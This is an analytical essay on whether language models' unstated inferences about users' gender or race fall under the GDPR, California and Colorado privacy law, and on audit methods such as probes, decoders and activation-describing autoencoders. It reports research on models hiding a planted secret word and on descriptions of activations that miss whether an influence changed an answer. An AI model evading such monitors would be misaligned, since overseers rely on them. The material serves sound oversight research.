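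Elena could compare the representation of her gender to SCHUFA's score, and compare the chatbot's reply to the bank's refusal. Like the score, the representation comes before the outcome and may influence it. But the score assessed exactly what the bank wanted to know and nearly always determined its decision, while a gender representation is one of many influences on a reply. Elena can also choose whether to follow career suggestions, so they probably don't affect her as significantly as being refused credit.

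The ruling fits recruitment much better. Suppose Elena applies for a hospital job, a language model ranks 100 applicants, and the recruiter interviews the top 20. The ranking is then very likely a decision under Article 22, even if a person sends the rejection emails. The model's representation of her gender would be an input to that decision, like a single factor in a credit score. If Marcus applied and the model's representation of his race counted as special category data, Article 22(4) would generally forbid basing the ranking on it without his explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

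### Would the recruiter have to reveal it?

Someone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what that means began when a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit, told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data equally, and withheld the rest as a trade secret.

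The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. She had to be able to see which of her data the firm had used. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also ruled that the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

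Suppose the recruiter's model ranks Elena 24th, so she gets no interview. When an auditor changes only the name on her application, to Marco, it ranks 15th. If the recruiter told her only that the model had compared her experience with the job description, it would leave out part of the procedure the model actually applied. The recruiter would probably have to tell her that a man's name would have got her an interview.

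It could do so without mentioning activations. Her name is personal data that the model used, so the court's suggestion covers the effect of changing it, whether or not the representation is also personal data. If the representation is personal data, Elena can also argue that it belongs on the list of data used. In practice, she would learn more from her ranking under another name than from a probe reading. But changing the name would miss any effect of gender cues in her job history or writing style. The recruiter would need steering and access to the model's internals to measure that effect.

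The recruiter's best defence is that it didn't know how its system worked. Dun & Bradstreet Austria doesn't address this defence directly, because the credit firm presumably knew how its own scoring worked. But a duty to explain the procedure actually applied suggests a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out what it was. Otherwise, a company that understood its system poorly would have to explain less than one that understood it well.

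None of this helps Elena much with the career chatbot. Article 15 guarantees an explanation of the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, and career suggestions probably don't qualify. She could still ask for the personal data behind the advice, but the inference would no longer exist.

### Looking for the problem in advance

Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it begins any processing likely to create a high risk to people. Such processing includes systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions, so the recruiter would need an assessment. The career company might need one too, depending on how many people it advises and what its model infers. An impact assessment is easier than answering an access request, because the company doesn't have to recover what the model inferred about any particular customer. It can invent 1,000 applications,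 change only the names, and use probes and steering to see whether gender affects the ranking.

Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrate one such test on a simulated log of 6,000 loan accounts. Their simulated agent guesses each borrower's gender from the name, with about 85% accuracy. It proposes adverse action, such as freezing the account, for 36.9% of the borrowers it classifies as women and 31.2% of those it classifies as men. That difference could reflect different risks of default, so the test compares accounts with similar risk scores, and it still finds a gap of 6.0 percentage points. The simulation had this bias built in, so the result shows that the test can detect such a bias, not that real agents have one.

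The test also covers borrowers whose gender the agent inferred wrongly. There were 902 of them, and 314 faced adverse action. If the agent froze a man's account because it had classified him as a woman, an audit based only on borrowers' actual gender would not identify him as a victim of that bias. A recruiter or career company would therefore have to compare outcomes by customers' inferred gender as well as their actual gender.

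The simulated agent wrote its guesses in its reasoning, so they were available to the test. The book gives companies three duties: to know what their agents infer, to prevent inferences that have no purpose, and to let people correct or erase any that an agent keeps in memory. It acknowledges that all three depend on the inference being "explicit enough to be found", and that a model may act on an attribute it never names. If the agent did not write an inference down, the company would have to use a probe's reading instead, and any errors in the probe would carry over into the comparison.

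## Would rules aimed at inferences work better?

Most of the GDPR's duties are easier to apply to a stored record than to an inference a model makes in passing. Some lawyers have therefore proposed rules about drawing inferences, and California and Colorado already have laws that explicitly mention inferences. Nearly all of these rules are written for companies that chose to draw the inference, so they don't fit Elena's case as well as they first seem to. Discrimination law avoids that problem because it applies to how the company treats her.

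### The gap in the GDPR

In their 2019 article, Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data. They argued that even if an inference counts as personal data, people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or transfer it than they have over data they supplied, partly because companies can invoke trade secrets. They thought the classification mattered less than whether people have any control over how others see them.

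Wachter and Mittelstadt traced the problem to the CJEU's view of the purpose of data protection law. The court let people check whether a company had obtained accurate data lawfully, but they had to rely on other laws if they disagreed with the resulting judgement. That works for an exam candidate, who can appeal to the examining body, and for an asylum seeker, who can go to court. In a 2018 summary of their argument, Wachter and Mittelstadt pointed out that private companies have fewer binding rules about how they assess people. The right to contest an automated decision under Article 22 does not fill this gap, because a challenge needs some standard that the decision broke.

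*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since entitled people to a better explanation of automated decisions, but a company could explain accurately how it reached a conclusion without showing that the conclusion was reasonable.

### Which inferences the new right would cover

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" that would cover only high-risk inferences. They call an inference high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. They also call it high-risk if it is hard to verify and someone uses it to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, the proposal covers such decisions even when a human takes part in them.

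The article treats either condition as enough, but leaves open whether both should be required. The 2018 summary joins them with "and". Requiring both makes a large difference for demographic inferences, which are usually easy to verify by asking the person.

The representation of Elena as female probably meets neither condition. She can say whether she is a woman, career suggestions are not an important decision in this sense, and few people would find it invasive for a chatbot to guess their gender from their first name. A representation of Marcus Washington's race could meet the privacy condition, but the proposal would not cover it if the inference also had to be hard to verify. The proposal fits the hospital recruiter best. If the recruiter's model represents an applicant as incompetent, nobody can easily check that judgement, and the applicant may be turned down because of it.

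### What a company would have to justify

The company would have to justify the data it relies on, the relevance of the inference, and the reliability of the method before it used high-risk inferences on a large scale. It could still experiment first, since the justification would require tests.

Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring. According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, a provision in force from 2010 required scientifically sound methods and relevant data. It also banned predictions based only on someone's address and required lenders that used addresses at all to tell the customer.

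If the hospital recruiter wanted its model to infer how suitable each applicant is, it would have to explain why an application is an acceptable basis for that inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt worried about invasive or counterintuitive sources, such as mouse movements, or Facebook friends in a loan decision. A CV is a much more obvious basis for judging a nurse. But a language model processes the whole document, including the applicant's first name, and the recruiter cannot list in advance every detail that will influence the ranking.

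To justify relevance, the recruiter would have to explain what the inference has to do with the job, which is easy for suitability and very difficult for gender. However, the recruiter might never have to justify the gender inference, because the proposal requires companies to disclose the "intended content or purpose" of their inferences, and the recruiter intended to infer only suitability.

Reliability raises the same problem, because the recruiter would have no reason to measure the accuracy of an inference it did not know about. Even if it did, a single overall accuracy score could mislead. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly stated their demographics, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to guess each user's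 gender, age bracket and country. Its gender guesses scored 0.76 on weighted F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect, yet it classified half of the women as men. It also did not guess the correct age bracket for anyone aged 45 or over.

The researchers asked for these guesses, so the figures do not show how accurate an inference would be if the model never stated it. They are still a reason for a company to report its errors separately for each group. Even accurate inferences can be harmful, since a model could correctly identify every woman and then rank women lower.

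### Challenging the inference afterwards

After the company had drawn an inference, the person could challenge it as inaccurate or unreasonable and supply more information. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish a verifiable inference, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", from a prediction, such as that Jade will default on a loan within five years. If the inference about Jessie was wrong, Jessie could show this, and the company would presumably correct it, since it wants accurate data too. Jade could not disprove the prediction yet, but she could argue that the company had used irrelevant data or an unreliable method.

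The company would not have to change its assessment. Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted to leave companies free to decide how to judge people, and hoped that a required dialogue would persuade them to correct mistakes. This makes the right easier for companies to comply with but less useful to an applicant who has already been rejected.

Andrea, the male nurse whom the model represents as a woman, would have a case like Jessie's. An applicant whom the model wrongly represents as inexperienced could point to ten years in intensive care. But both would have to know what the model had inferred, and they would not learn this from the company's advance disclosure if it covered only intended inferences.

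### Could the proposal reach an unplanned inference?

Another of Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirements offers a way around this problem. Companies would have to disclose how far their inferences rely on proxies, such as postcodes, for sensitive attributes. The recruiter does intend to infer suitability, so it would have to disclose how far its ranking relies on first names as a proxy for gender, even if it had never meant to infer gender. Nobody would have to decide whether activations are personal data.

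The proposal refers only to "known" proxies, but a model may use cues that nobody has recognised. To cover those, the right would have to include a duty to look for unintended inferences as well as to justify intended ones. That would cost more, especially for a small company that rents its model. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that even their version would have to be balanced against trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business.

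### Treating inference as collection

*Towards a Legal Reconceptualization of Algorithmic ‘Inferences’ as ‘Collection’ of Personal Data*, a 2025 opinion article in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, proposes a simpler change. It argues that the law should treat inferring personal data as equivalent to collecting them, although the two are different computations. Data minimisation would then restrict what companies infer just as it restricts what they collect. In support, the article cites the CJEU's ruling in *Schrems v Meta*, which applied data minimisation to Facebook's use of personal data for advertising.

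Rules aimed at inferences would close an obvious loophole. If the career company has no good reason to require customers to state their ethnicity when they sign up, it should not be allowed to infer it from their surnames instead. The Canadian privacy commissioners reasoned similarly about the shopping-mall cameras when they treated creating face numbers as a further collection of personal information.

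However, a company can't remove an attribute from its model as easily as it can delete a question from a form, because it doesn't know everything the model represents and no setting removes a single attribute. The proposal also needs a rule for when an inference has taken place. If every attribute that a probe could read counted as collected, the company would need a purpose for many facts about each customer, most of which might never affect a reply. If only attributes that changed the reply counted, the company would have to test for those changes before it knew what it had collected.

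### California: inferences that create a profile

California has moved some way towards treating inference as collection. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people request the information a business has "collected about" them. One argument was that this excluded inferences, because a business generates them itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the Attorney General's opinion on the Act, Bonta and Lee (2022) rejected that argument. They reasoned that the legislature had written "about" the consumer, not "from" the consumer, so an inference a business creates counts as information it has collected about that person.

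The distinction may still limit other rights. *What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) argues that the Act's wording restricts some of these rights to information collected directly from the consumer. Bonta and Lee themselves describe the right to delete as covering information that a business collects "from" people. A Californian might therefore be able to see an inference but not have it deleted.

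The Act defines an inference as "the derivation of information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from facts or another source. A representation of gender that a model computes from Elena's name and job could fit this definition, since it does not require words or a stored record. But an inference falls under the Act's specific entry for inferences only if it meets two conditions.

- **The business drew it from information the Act lists.** Elena's case meets this condition easily, because the list includes names and employment information. It also includes other inferences, so a conclusion about suitability that the model drew from her inferred gender would qualify as well.
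- **The business drew it "to create a profile about a consumer".** Bonta and Lee read this as predicting a salient characteristic of the person. They exclude inferences that a business uses for reasons other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior".

They illustrate the second condition with a delivery. A business combines a customer's address with postal information to work out the nine-digit zip code, delivers the parcel and deletes the code. The business doesn't have to disclose that inference, because it never used the code to identify or predict anything about the customer.

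Elena's company could compare the activations to the zip code, since the model computes them to complete one task and the server then overwrites them. The comparison is good if the representation of her gender has no effect on the reply, although gender is a characteristic of Elena and a zip code describes where a parcel should go. It is much weaker if the representation does affect the reply, for example by changing which jobs the chatbot suggests, because that may affect what she applies for.

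Even if the activations met both conditions, Elena might receive nothing. The opinion is about inferences that a business "holds", and a business has at least 45 days to answer a request. By then it would no longer hold the inferences in the activations. The opinion would help her more if the company had run a probe and saved the result. The company might call its method a trade secret, but Bonta and Lee concluded that it would still have to disclose the method's individual results unless it could show that those were trade secrets too.

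### Colorado: delete it within 24 hours

Colorado's rules come closer to dealing with short-lived inferences. The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Defined Terms* defines "sensitive data inferences" as inferences "made by a Controller" from personal data and "used to indicate" racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, or citizenship. The definition omits gender, age and class, so Elena would have no claim, but Marcus might if he lived in Denver.

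The definition requires someone to have made the inference. In the rules' example, location data become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore religious. A surname would not meet the definition if a company could infer race from it but hasn't. In this respect the rule is narrower than the CJEU's wording in *Lindenapotheke*.

Whether activations meet the definition depends mainly on the words "used to indicate". Marcus could argue that later layers of the model use the representation as an indication of his race when they compute the reply. The company could answer that indicating something means telling someone, and that nobody learned anything. Marcus's reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "indicate" a little, but it becomes more plausible if steering shows that the representation changes the advice. The words "made by a Controller"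 are less of an obstacle, since a company that decides to run a model on its customers' messages can hardly say that someone else produced the results.

Companies normally need consent for sensitive data inferences. Under the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, they don't need it for people over 13 if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a representation of Marcus's race, assuming it counts as an inference.

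| Condition | If the company runs the model itself | If the company rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer | Doubtful; career advice is an obvious purpose, but customers may not expect it to involve their race | Equally doubtful |
| The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours | Met if the server overwrites the activations and any cache in time | Depends on the provider; a cache that lasts several days would fail if it preserves the inference |
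| The company does not share the inference with processors, affiliates or third parties | Met if everything stays on its own servers | Doubtful, because the provider computes the inference |
| The company uses the data and the inference only for the purpose it disclosed | Met if it uses them only to give advice | Not met if the provider also uses them for something undisclosed |

The 24 hours run from the collection of the inference or the end of the processing, whichever comes first. The time limit helps Marcus in one way, because an exemption for inferences that a company deletes within a day would be unnecessary if the rules didn't cover such inferences. A short-lived inference can therefore still be a sensitive data inference in Colorado, although the company may not have to get consent.

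To use the exemption, the company must also describe the inferences in its privacy notice and explain in its risk assessment how it deletes them and verifies the deletion. A company can't describe an inference it doesn't know its model makes, so on Marcus's reading, the company would need his consent for an inference that lasted less than a second. A competitor that had tested its model and published a notice might not need consent, which would at least reward companies for testing. On the company's reading of "used to indicate", neither company would have any duty under this rule, so testing would bring no such benefit.

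Deletion also protects Marcus less than it seems to, because the company can keep the surname that led to the inference.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* explains that the rules are a compromise. The department was concerned that companies often infer sensitive information without people's knowledge, but recognised that asking for consent to every inference could be a burden. The inference rule seems settled for now, since the department's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) kept sensitive inferences within the definition of sensitive data.

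### Regulating what companies do with data

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that protecting data by listing sensitive traits, as Colorado does, will not work because the categories are arbitrary, their boundaries are unclear, and companies can easily use ordinary data as a proxy for a listed trait. Where the law also protects data from which someone could infer a listed trait, Solove argues, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations are probably already breaking the law. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data.

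A rule about harm suits Elena's case well because it could let the chatbot use her gender to choose Italian word endings but not to steer her away from management jobs.

Wachter and Mittelstadt agree with much of this. They recommend basing protection mainly on how companies use data and the effects of that use, and only secondarily on where the data came from. They also want the law to rely less on whether a person is identifiable. Their example is a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast someone pushes it. The trolley can influence customers without identifying them, just as a chatbot can give gendered advice to someone who has not logged in.

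But harm can be difficult to measure. A chatbot that mentions management slightly less often to women may not noticeably harm any one of them, even if it affects the careers of many. Elena might never know which suggestion she had missed. A rule based only on proven harm would also apply too late, so the risk part of Solove's proposal is important. A rule based on risk could require a company to test a career chatbot before launch, without requiring the same for a chatbot that only converts recipes from ounces to grams.

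### The law of everything

Purtova reaches a more radical conclusion. She welcomed the broad definition of personal data as things stood in 2018, but warned of a future in which almost any information relates to somebody and the GDPR's intensive duties become impossible to maintain. She proposed that the law should then abandon the distinction between personal and non-personal data. All data processing would trigger some protection, scaled to the situation.

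Under such a law, nobody would need to decide whether activations are personal data, because running the model would trigger protection either way. The question would instead be how much protection Elena should get, which might not be easier to answer. Someone would still have to decide how much the representation of her gender mattered, and its effect on her advice would presumably be relevant again.

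Other lawyers doubt that the law is heading there. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) argues that personal data is a broad concept but not a limitless one. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue instead that a broad definition has less effect than Purtova fears because people have so few effective rights over inferences. This implies that Elena could win the argument about classification and gain little from it. If courts strengthened those rights for every inference, Purtova's warning would become more serious. Limiting the stronger rights to high-risk inferences would avoid much of that problem, but it would leave out Elena's career chatbot.

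### Relying on discrimination law

Discrimination law already regulates some of the effects that make these inferences worrying. The EU's 2006 directive on the equal treatment of men and women at work bans direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex. It also bans indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The directive covers recruitment and access to vocational guidance, so Elena could also argue that it applies to the career chatbot. A court would have to decide whether worse suggestions from a private company's software count.

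If an auditor finds that Elena would have got an interview for the hospital job under a man's name, that is strong evidence of discrimination. She would not need to prove that the model's activations represented her as female, that the representation was personal data, or that the recruiter intended to discriminate. Once she has established facts that suggest discrimination, the directive requires the employer to prove that there was none.

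Discrimination law can also reach cases that a rule about inferences would miss. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, salary recommendations differed slightly by age, partly because of what people had been discussing. If a model produced such a difference without representing anyone's age, a rule about inferences would not apply, but the ban on indirect discrimination could still cover the result if it occurred in recruitment.

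But the EU's equality directives do not cover social class, so they do not protect a user who gets worse travel advice because a model represents them as poor. They cover some traits only at work, and they do not apply when a model represents a customer's race but treats the customer no differently. Someone who objects to the inference itself rather than its consequences would have to rely on data protection law.

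The other difficulty is getting evidence. Bonta and Lee observe that people may never learn that a discriminatory automated decision has kept an offer from them. A rejected applicant at least knows she was rejected, but Elena sees only her own career suggestions, which look reasonable. To detect discrimination, she would need to know what the chatbot tells men with the same experience. An auditor can find this out with only black-box access, by sending many pairs of messages that differ only in the name.

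## Can auditors detect unverbalised inferences?

An auditor can use paired messages to show that the career chatbot treats Elena differently from a man with the same experience, but not to show what the model represented about her. A regulator might want to know whether the activations encode her gender, whether that representation affects the replies, or whether an auditor can rule out such an inference. The tools for finding these inferences have improved quickly since 2024. Showing that a model does not make them is much harder, because an audit that finds none may have had little chance of detecting them.

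### Why a failed probe does not clear a model

If a probe for gender does no better than chance, either the model does not represent gender or the test was too weak to detect it. Hai and Li (2026) developed a theory for telling these apart in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. In the theory, a probe's score depends on how far apart the model places the two groups, how curved the activation space is, what share of the test texts contain demographic evidence, and how many texts there are.

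Imagine each text's activations as a point. Texts about women form one cloud of points and texts about men form another. The separation, *s*, is the distance between the centres of the clouds, measured against their spread. Texts with no demographic evidence fall midway between the two. If α is the share of texts that do contain evidence, the best AUC that any probe can reach is

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

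where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. Each term covers one kind of pair that the probe has to rank, with one text from each group. In the first, both texts contain evidence, so the probe has the full distance *s* to work with. In the second, only one does, which halves the distance. In the third, neither does, and the probe can only guess. Under the theory's assumptions, a more complex classifier cannot beat this limit either.

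Hai and Li tested the formula on six open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of the much older GPT-2, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, the probes scored an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences named one, probes on the same unchanged models scored between 0.67 and 0.73. At that share, the formula gives a maximum of 0.755 (0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245) for widely separated groups.

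Curvature matters because a linear probe measures distance in a straight line. Madrid and Wellington are almost 20,000 kilometres apart over the Earth's surface but less than 13,000 kilometres apart through its centre. If activations lie on a curved surface, two groups can also be far apart along the surface but much closer in a straight line. A more flexible probe could in principle follow the surface, but in simulations with realistic noise it recovered none of the extra distance. On real activations, with 300 texts, flexible probes usually did worse than simple ones. Hai and Li's estimates of curvature are also rough, so curvature may explain why a probe fails, but auditors can't yet correct for it.

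### How many conversations would an auditor need?

Suppose an auditor tests the career chatbot on conversations with equal numbers of women and men. The model represents gender very clearly whenever a conversation contains a cue, and not at all otherwise. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the representation. Hai and Li's rule for the number of test conversations is then

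n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%.

| Share of conversations with a cue | Best possible AUC | Test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 |
| 1% | 0.510 | 21,000 |

If one conversation in ten contains a cue and the auditor tests only 100 conversations, even a perfect probe will miss the model's representation of gender about half the time. The company could then truthfully announce that an audit had found no sign of it. Hai and Li advise reporting such a result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

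The figures in the table are minimums, because real probes fall somewhat short of the theoretical best. Hai and Li would also roughly double the required sample if the auditor uses the same conversations in turn for training and testing. Even a large audit can't rule out these inferences entirely. If the auditor finds nothing in 21,000 conversations, the share in which the model clearly represents gender is probably below 1%, but for a service with a million customers that could still be thousands of people.

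The theory changes how to interpret the weak probe results that Neplenbroek and colleagues reported on real conversations. They had thousands of conversations, so sample size is unlikely to be the main problem. We would expect low scores if a model represented some users' demographics very clearly and had nothing to go on for the rest. We can therefore infer little about Elena, whose message contains both a name and a job, from an average over all users.

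Hai and Li's experiments used demographic words in short sentences, such as "He is a doctor", rather than messages from users. The mathematics should also apply to user messages, but the measured separations may not. When a language model rewrote the sentences more naturally, the separation fell by about half. It can also be hard to decide which texts contain evidence. A probe trained on explicitly gendered sentences could tell stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones in sentences that mentioned an occupation but no gender, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. An auditor who counted only explicit mentions of gender would classify Elena's "I'm a nurse" as neutral.

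An auditor can also miss an inference by testing the wrong layer. In the two models that Hai and Li scanned layer by layer, the last layer was never the best when only some sentences named a group, and the best layer varied with the model and the attribute. Testing many layers and attributes, however, makes false detections more likely. On pure noise, a set of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false detection between 83% and 95% of the time.

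### Asking a second model

A probe tests for one attribute that the auditor chose in advance. An auditor who trains one for gender will learn nothing from it about whether the model represents Elena as religious, ill or incompetent. Decoders are more flexible because they output text.

A decoder is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study with further training. The auditor runs Elena's message through the chatbot's model, saves the activations, and inserts them into the decoder's input in place of the vector for a placeholder word. The input also includes a question, such as "What gender does the model assume the user has?"

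To train a decoder, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who proposed the method in *LatentQA* (2024), got them by giving a model instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and trained the decoder to answer questions about how the model would behave. One use they suggested was to ask the decoder what biases a model has about a user, given the model's activations on the user's biography. Those answers are harder to check because nobody has written down what the model assumes about the user.

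In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, addressed this problem by inferring a model's assumptions from its answers to follow-up questions. They called such an assumption a "revealed belief". If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model directs them to an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. They generated prompts covering 80 user attributes, kept those where the model's answers matched the intended attribute, and trained decoders for two Llama models on up to 109,000 examples. They left gender, age and four other attributes out of the training so they could test the decoders on them.

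They then tried the decoder for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on real conversations from the PRISM project. It identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they simply asked Llama. It matched Llama's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, and beat a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. That is useful for someone like Andrea, the male nurse whom the model represents as a woman, because he needs a tool that reports what the model inferred about him even when the inference is wrong.

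At 73% agreement, the decoder still contradicts the model's own answers in more than a quarter of cases. Those answers are also an imperfect standard. Choi and colleagues got them by asking Llama to write a Wikipedia information box or an obituary for the user, which may itself prompt the model to choose a gender. When they asked for a story about the user instead, the main character was almost always female. They could not find neutral enough questions for any other attribute in these conversations, or for the larger model.

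The researchers also used the decoder to steer the model. Reading a single middle layer was often enough to predict the model's assumption, but steering worked reliably only with a decoder that read every layer. A decoder that predicts the assumption accurately may therefore still miss part of what shapes the reply.

### Can a decoder invent an attribute?

A decoder was trained on as much text as the model it studies, so it can make demographic inferences of its own. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives an example in its post on Activation Oracles, which are decoders trained on a wider range of questions. A model may represent several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could combine them itself and report "Irish", and the auditor would then attribute to the model an inference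 it never made.

The oracles' main tests avoided this problem by using secrets that researchers had planted. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the auditor asked the oracle for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks. This is good evidence that they can extract information a model doesn't state, but unlike a planted word, an assumption about a user has no single correct answer.

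*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to make invented answers easier to spot. An encoder, which doesn't see the auditor's question, reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder then answers the question using only those concepts. On gender and age, which were left out of the question-answering training, the system did about as well as an otherwise similar decoder that could read the full activations.

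An auditor can look up which concepts were active. In one example, the model's instructions stated that the user was a woman, and the active concepts included words such as "her", "girl" and "she", which support an answer of "female" quite directly. In another, the instructions implied a male user, and the active concepts included the names Jeff and Luis, although neither appeared in the conversation. These names support "male" only when combined with the knowledge that they are men's names, and the decoder could have supplied that knowledge. The list gives the auditor something to inspect, but it does not settle whether the model had already concluded that the user was male.

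### Describing activations without a question

An idea in a decoder's answer can come from the question rather than the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that uses no question. It trains two copies of a model together. The first converts an activation vector into a description a few short paragraphs long, and the second is trained to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activations. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the original vectors.

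According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when these can be inferred from context. In their most relevant case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and in one conversation before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data that paired English translations of messages with untranslated replies.

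This is close to what an auditor of Elena's chatbot would hope to find. The model had made an unstated, incorrect inference about where a user came from, the inference accompanied a visible change in the reply, and nobody had known to look for it. The researchers also had evidence besides the decoder's output. But they knew which conversations to examine because a reply in Russian is hard to miss. An auditor could not pick out conversations that way if the only sign were slightly more modest career advice.

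The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor could therefore give more weight to "the user is a woman" if it appeared at eight of the last ten tokens than if it appeared at one. But this is a rule of thumb, and the researchers established it for statements about the text, which anyone can check, not for statements about what the model had concluded.

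Repetition would not help if the describing model and the chatbot's model shared a stereotype. The describing model starts as a copy of the chatbot's model, so it also associates nurses with women. Linear probes are less prone to this problem because they are too simple to do much inference of their own.

### Finding an influence and measuring its effect

Even a correct description may not reveal whether an attribute changed the reply. Sood tested this with social pressure instead of demographics in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*. He asked two small open models survey questions with and without a nudge, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C, and recorded when the nudge changed the answer. He then tried to tell from the autoencoders' descriptions whether it had.

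The descriptions almost perfectly revealed which answer the model gave (AUC of at least 0.98), but barely revealed whether the nudge had changed that answer (AUC of about 0.6 at best). The activations did contain this information, since a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for one type of nudge and 0.68 for another. The descriptions did better on a second set of questions, which was easier because it contained only 32 distinct claims.

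Sood suggests that the training never rewarded the describing model for mentioning cause and effect. If that also holds for demographics, a description might correctly state that the chatbot took Elena for a woman and that it suggested nursing courses, without indicating whether the inference influenced the suggestion. The auditor would still need to use steering or compare replies to find out.

### What changing one cue can show

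To compare how often the career chatbot suggests management jobs to "Elena" and to "Marco", an auditor has to send each message many times, because the replies vary at random. If the true rate is 30% for both names, the rates in 100 replies to each could differ by 12 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 replies to each, a gap of more than about 4 points would be good evidence that the name made a difference.

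Such a gap shows different treatment, but the model could have associated Elena's name directly with certain jobs without representing her gender. It could also represent her gender without using it, which would produce no gap. These limits hardly matter if the law depends on how companies treat people, but if it depends on whether an item of data exists, this test cannot establish that.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a more direct black-box method. They gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that had no obvious demographic cues, and asked each model to guess the writer's gender, race, wealth and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. They measured how often the model named a group instead of declining, with zero as the ideal score.

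GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the writer's demographics almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed tended to describe the writer as male, white, well-off, urban and educated. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but inferred education for more than 95% of the questions, so a model that rarely infers one attribute may still often infer another.

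These rates measure how readily a model speculates when asked, so they are poor evidence of what it infers while answering an ordinary question about cruises. Adding an instruction to abstain nearly eliminated the guesses about gender and race, but the test cannot show whether the instruction also changed the activations. GPT-5's near-perfect score has the same limitation, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got stereotyped advice from it.

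A smaller part of the DAIQ study comes closer to testing for unverbalised inference. For three models, Panda and colleagues compared the ordinary reply to each question with the replies given when the writer was described as a man or as a woman. On average, the ordinary reply was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 from the version for a man and 0.96 from the version for a woman. All six comparisons went the same way, with differences of 0.01 to 0.03.

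A hidden assumption about gender would produce this pattern, but so would a direct link between the topic and a style of answer. For instance, the model might discuss cybersecurity in a style it also uses for men.

### Who can get inside the model?

The quality of the evidence depends heavily on access to the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can probe and steer an open model. With a closed model, outside researchers can usually send messages and read replies, but only the developer can save the activations. Anthropic used its autoencoders on unreleased versions of its own models but published trained autoencoders only for open models. Even these can be impractical for outsiders, and Sood left out the two largest because they did not fit on his hardware.

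Data protection authorities have much stronger powers. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out audits, order controllers and processors to provide any information the authorities need for their tasks, and access personal data and data-processing equipment. Because the article covers processors, an authority investigating Elena's career company could also question the firm that runs the model. The authority would not first have to decide that activations are personal data, because Elena's message is already personal data and the authority has good reason to examine how the company's software uses it.

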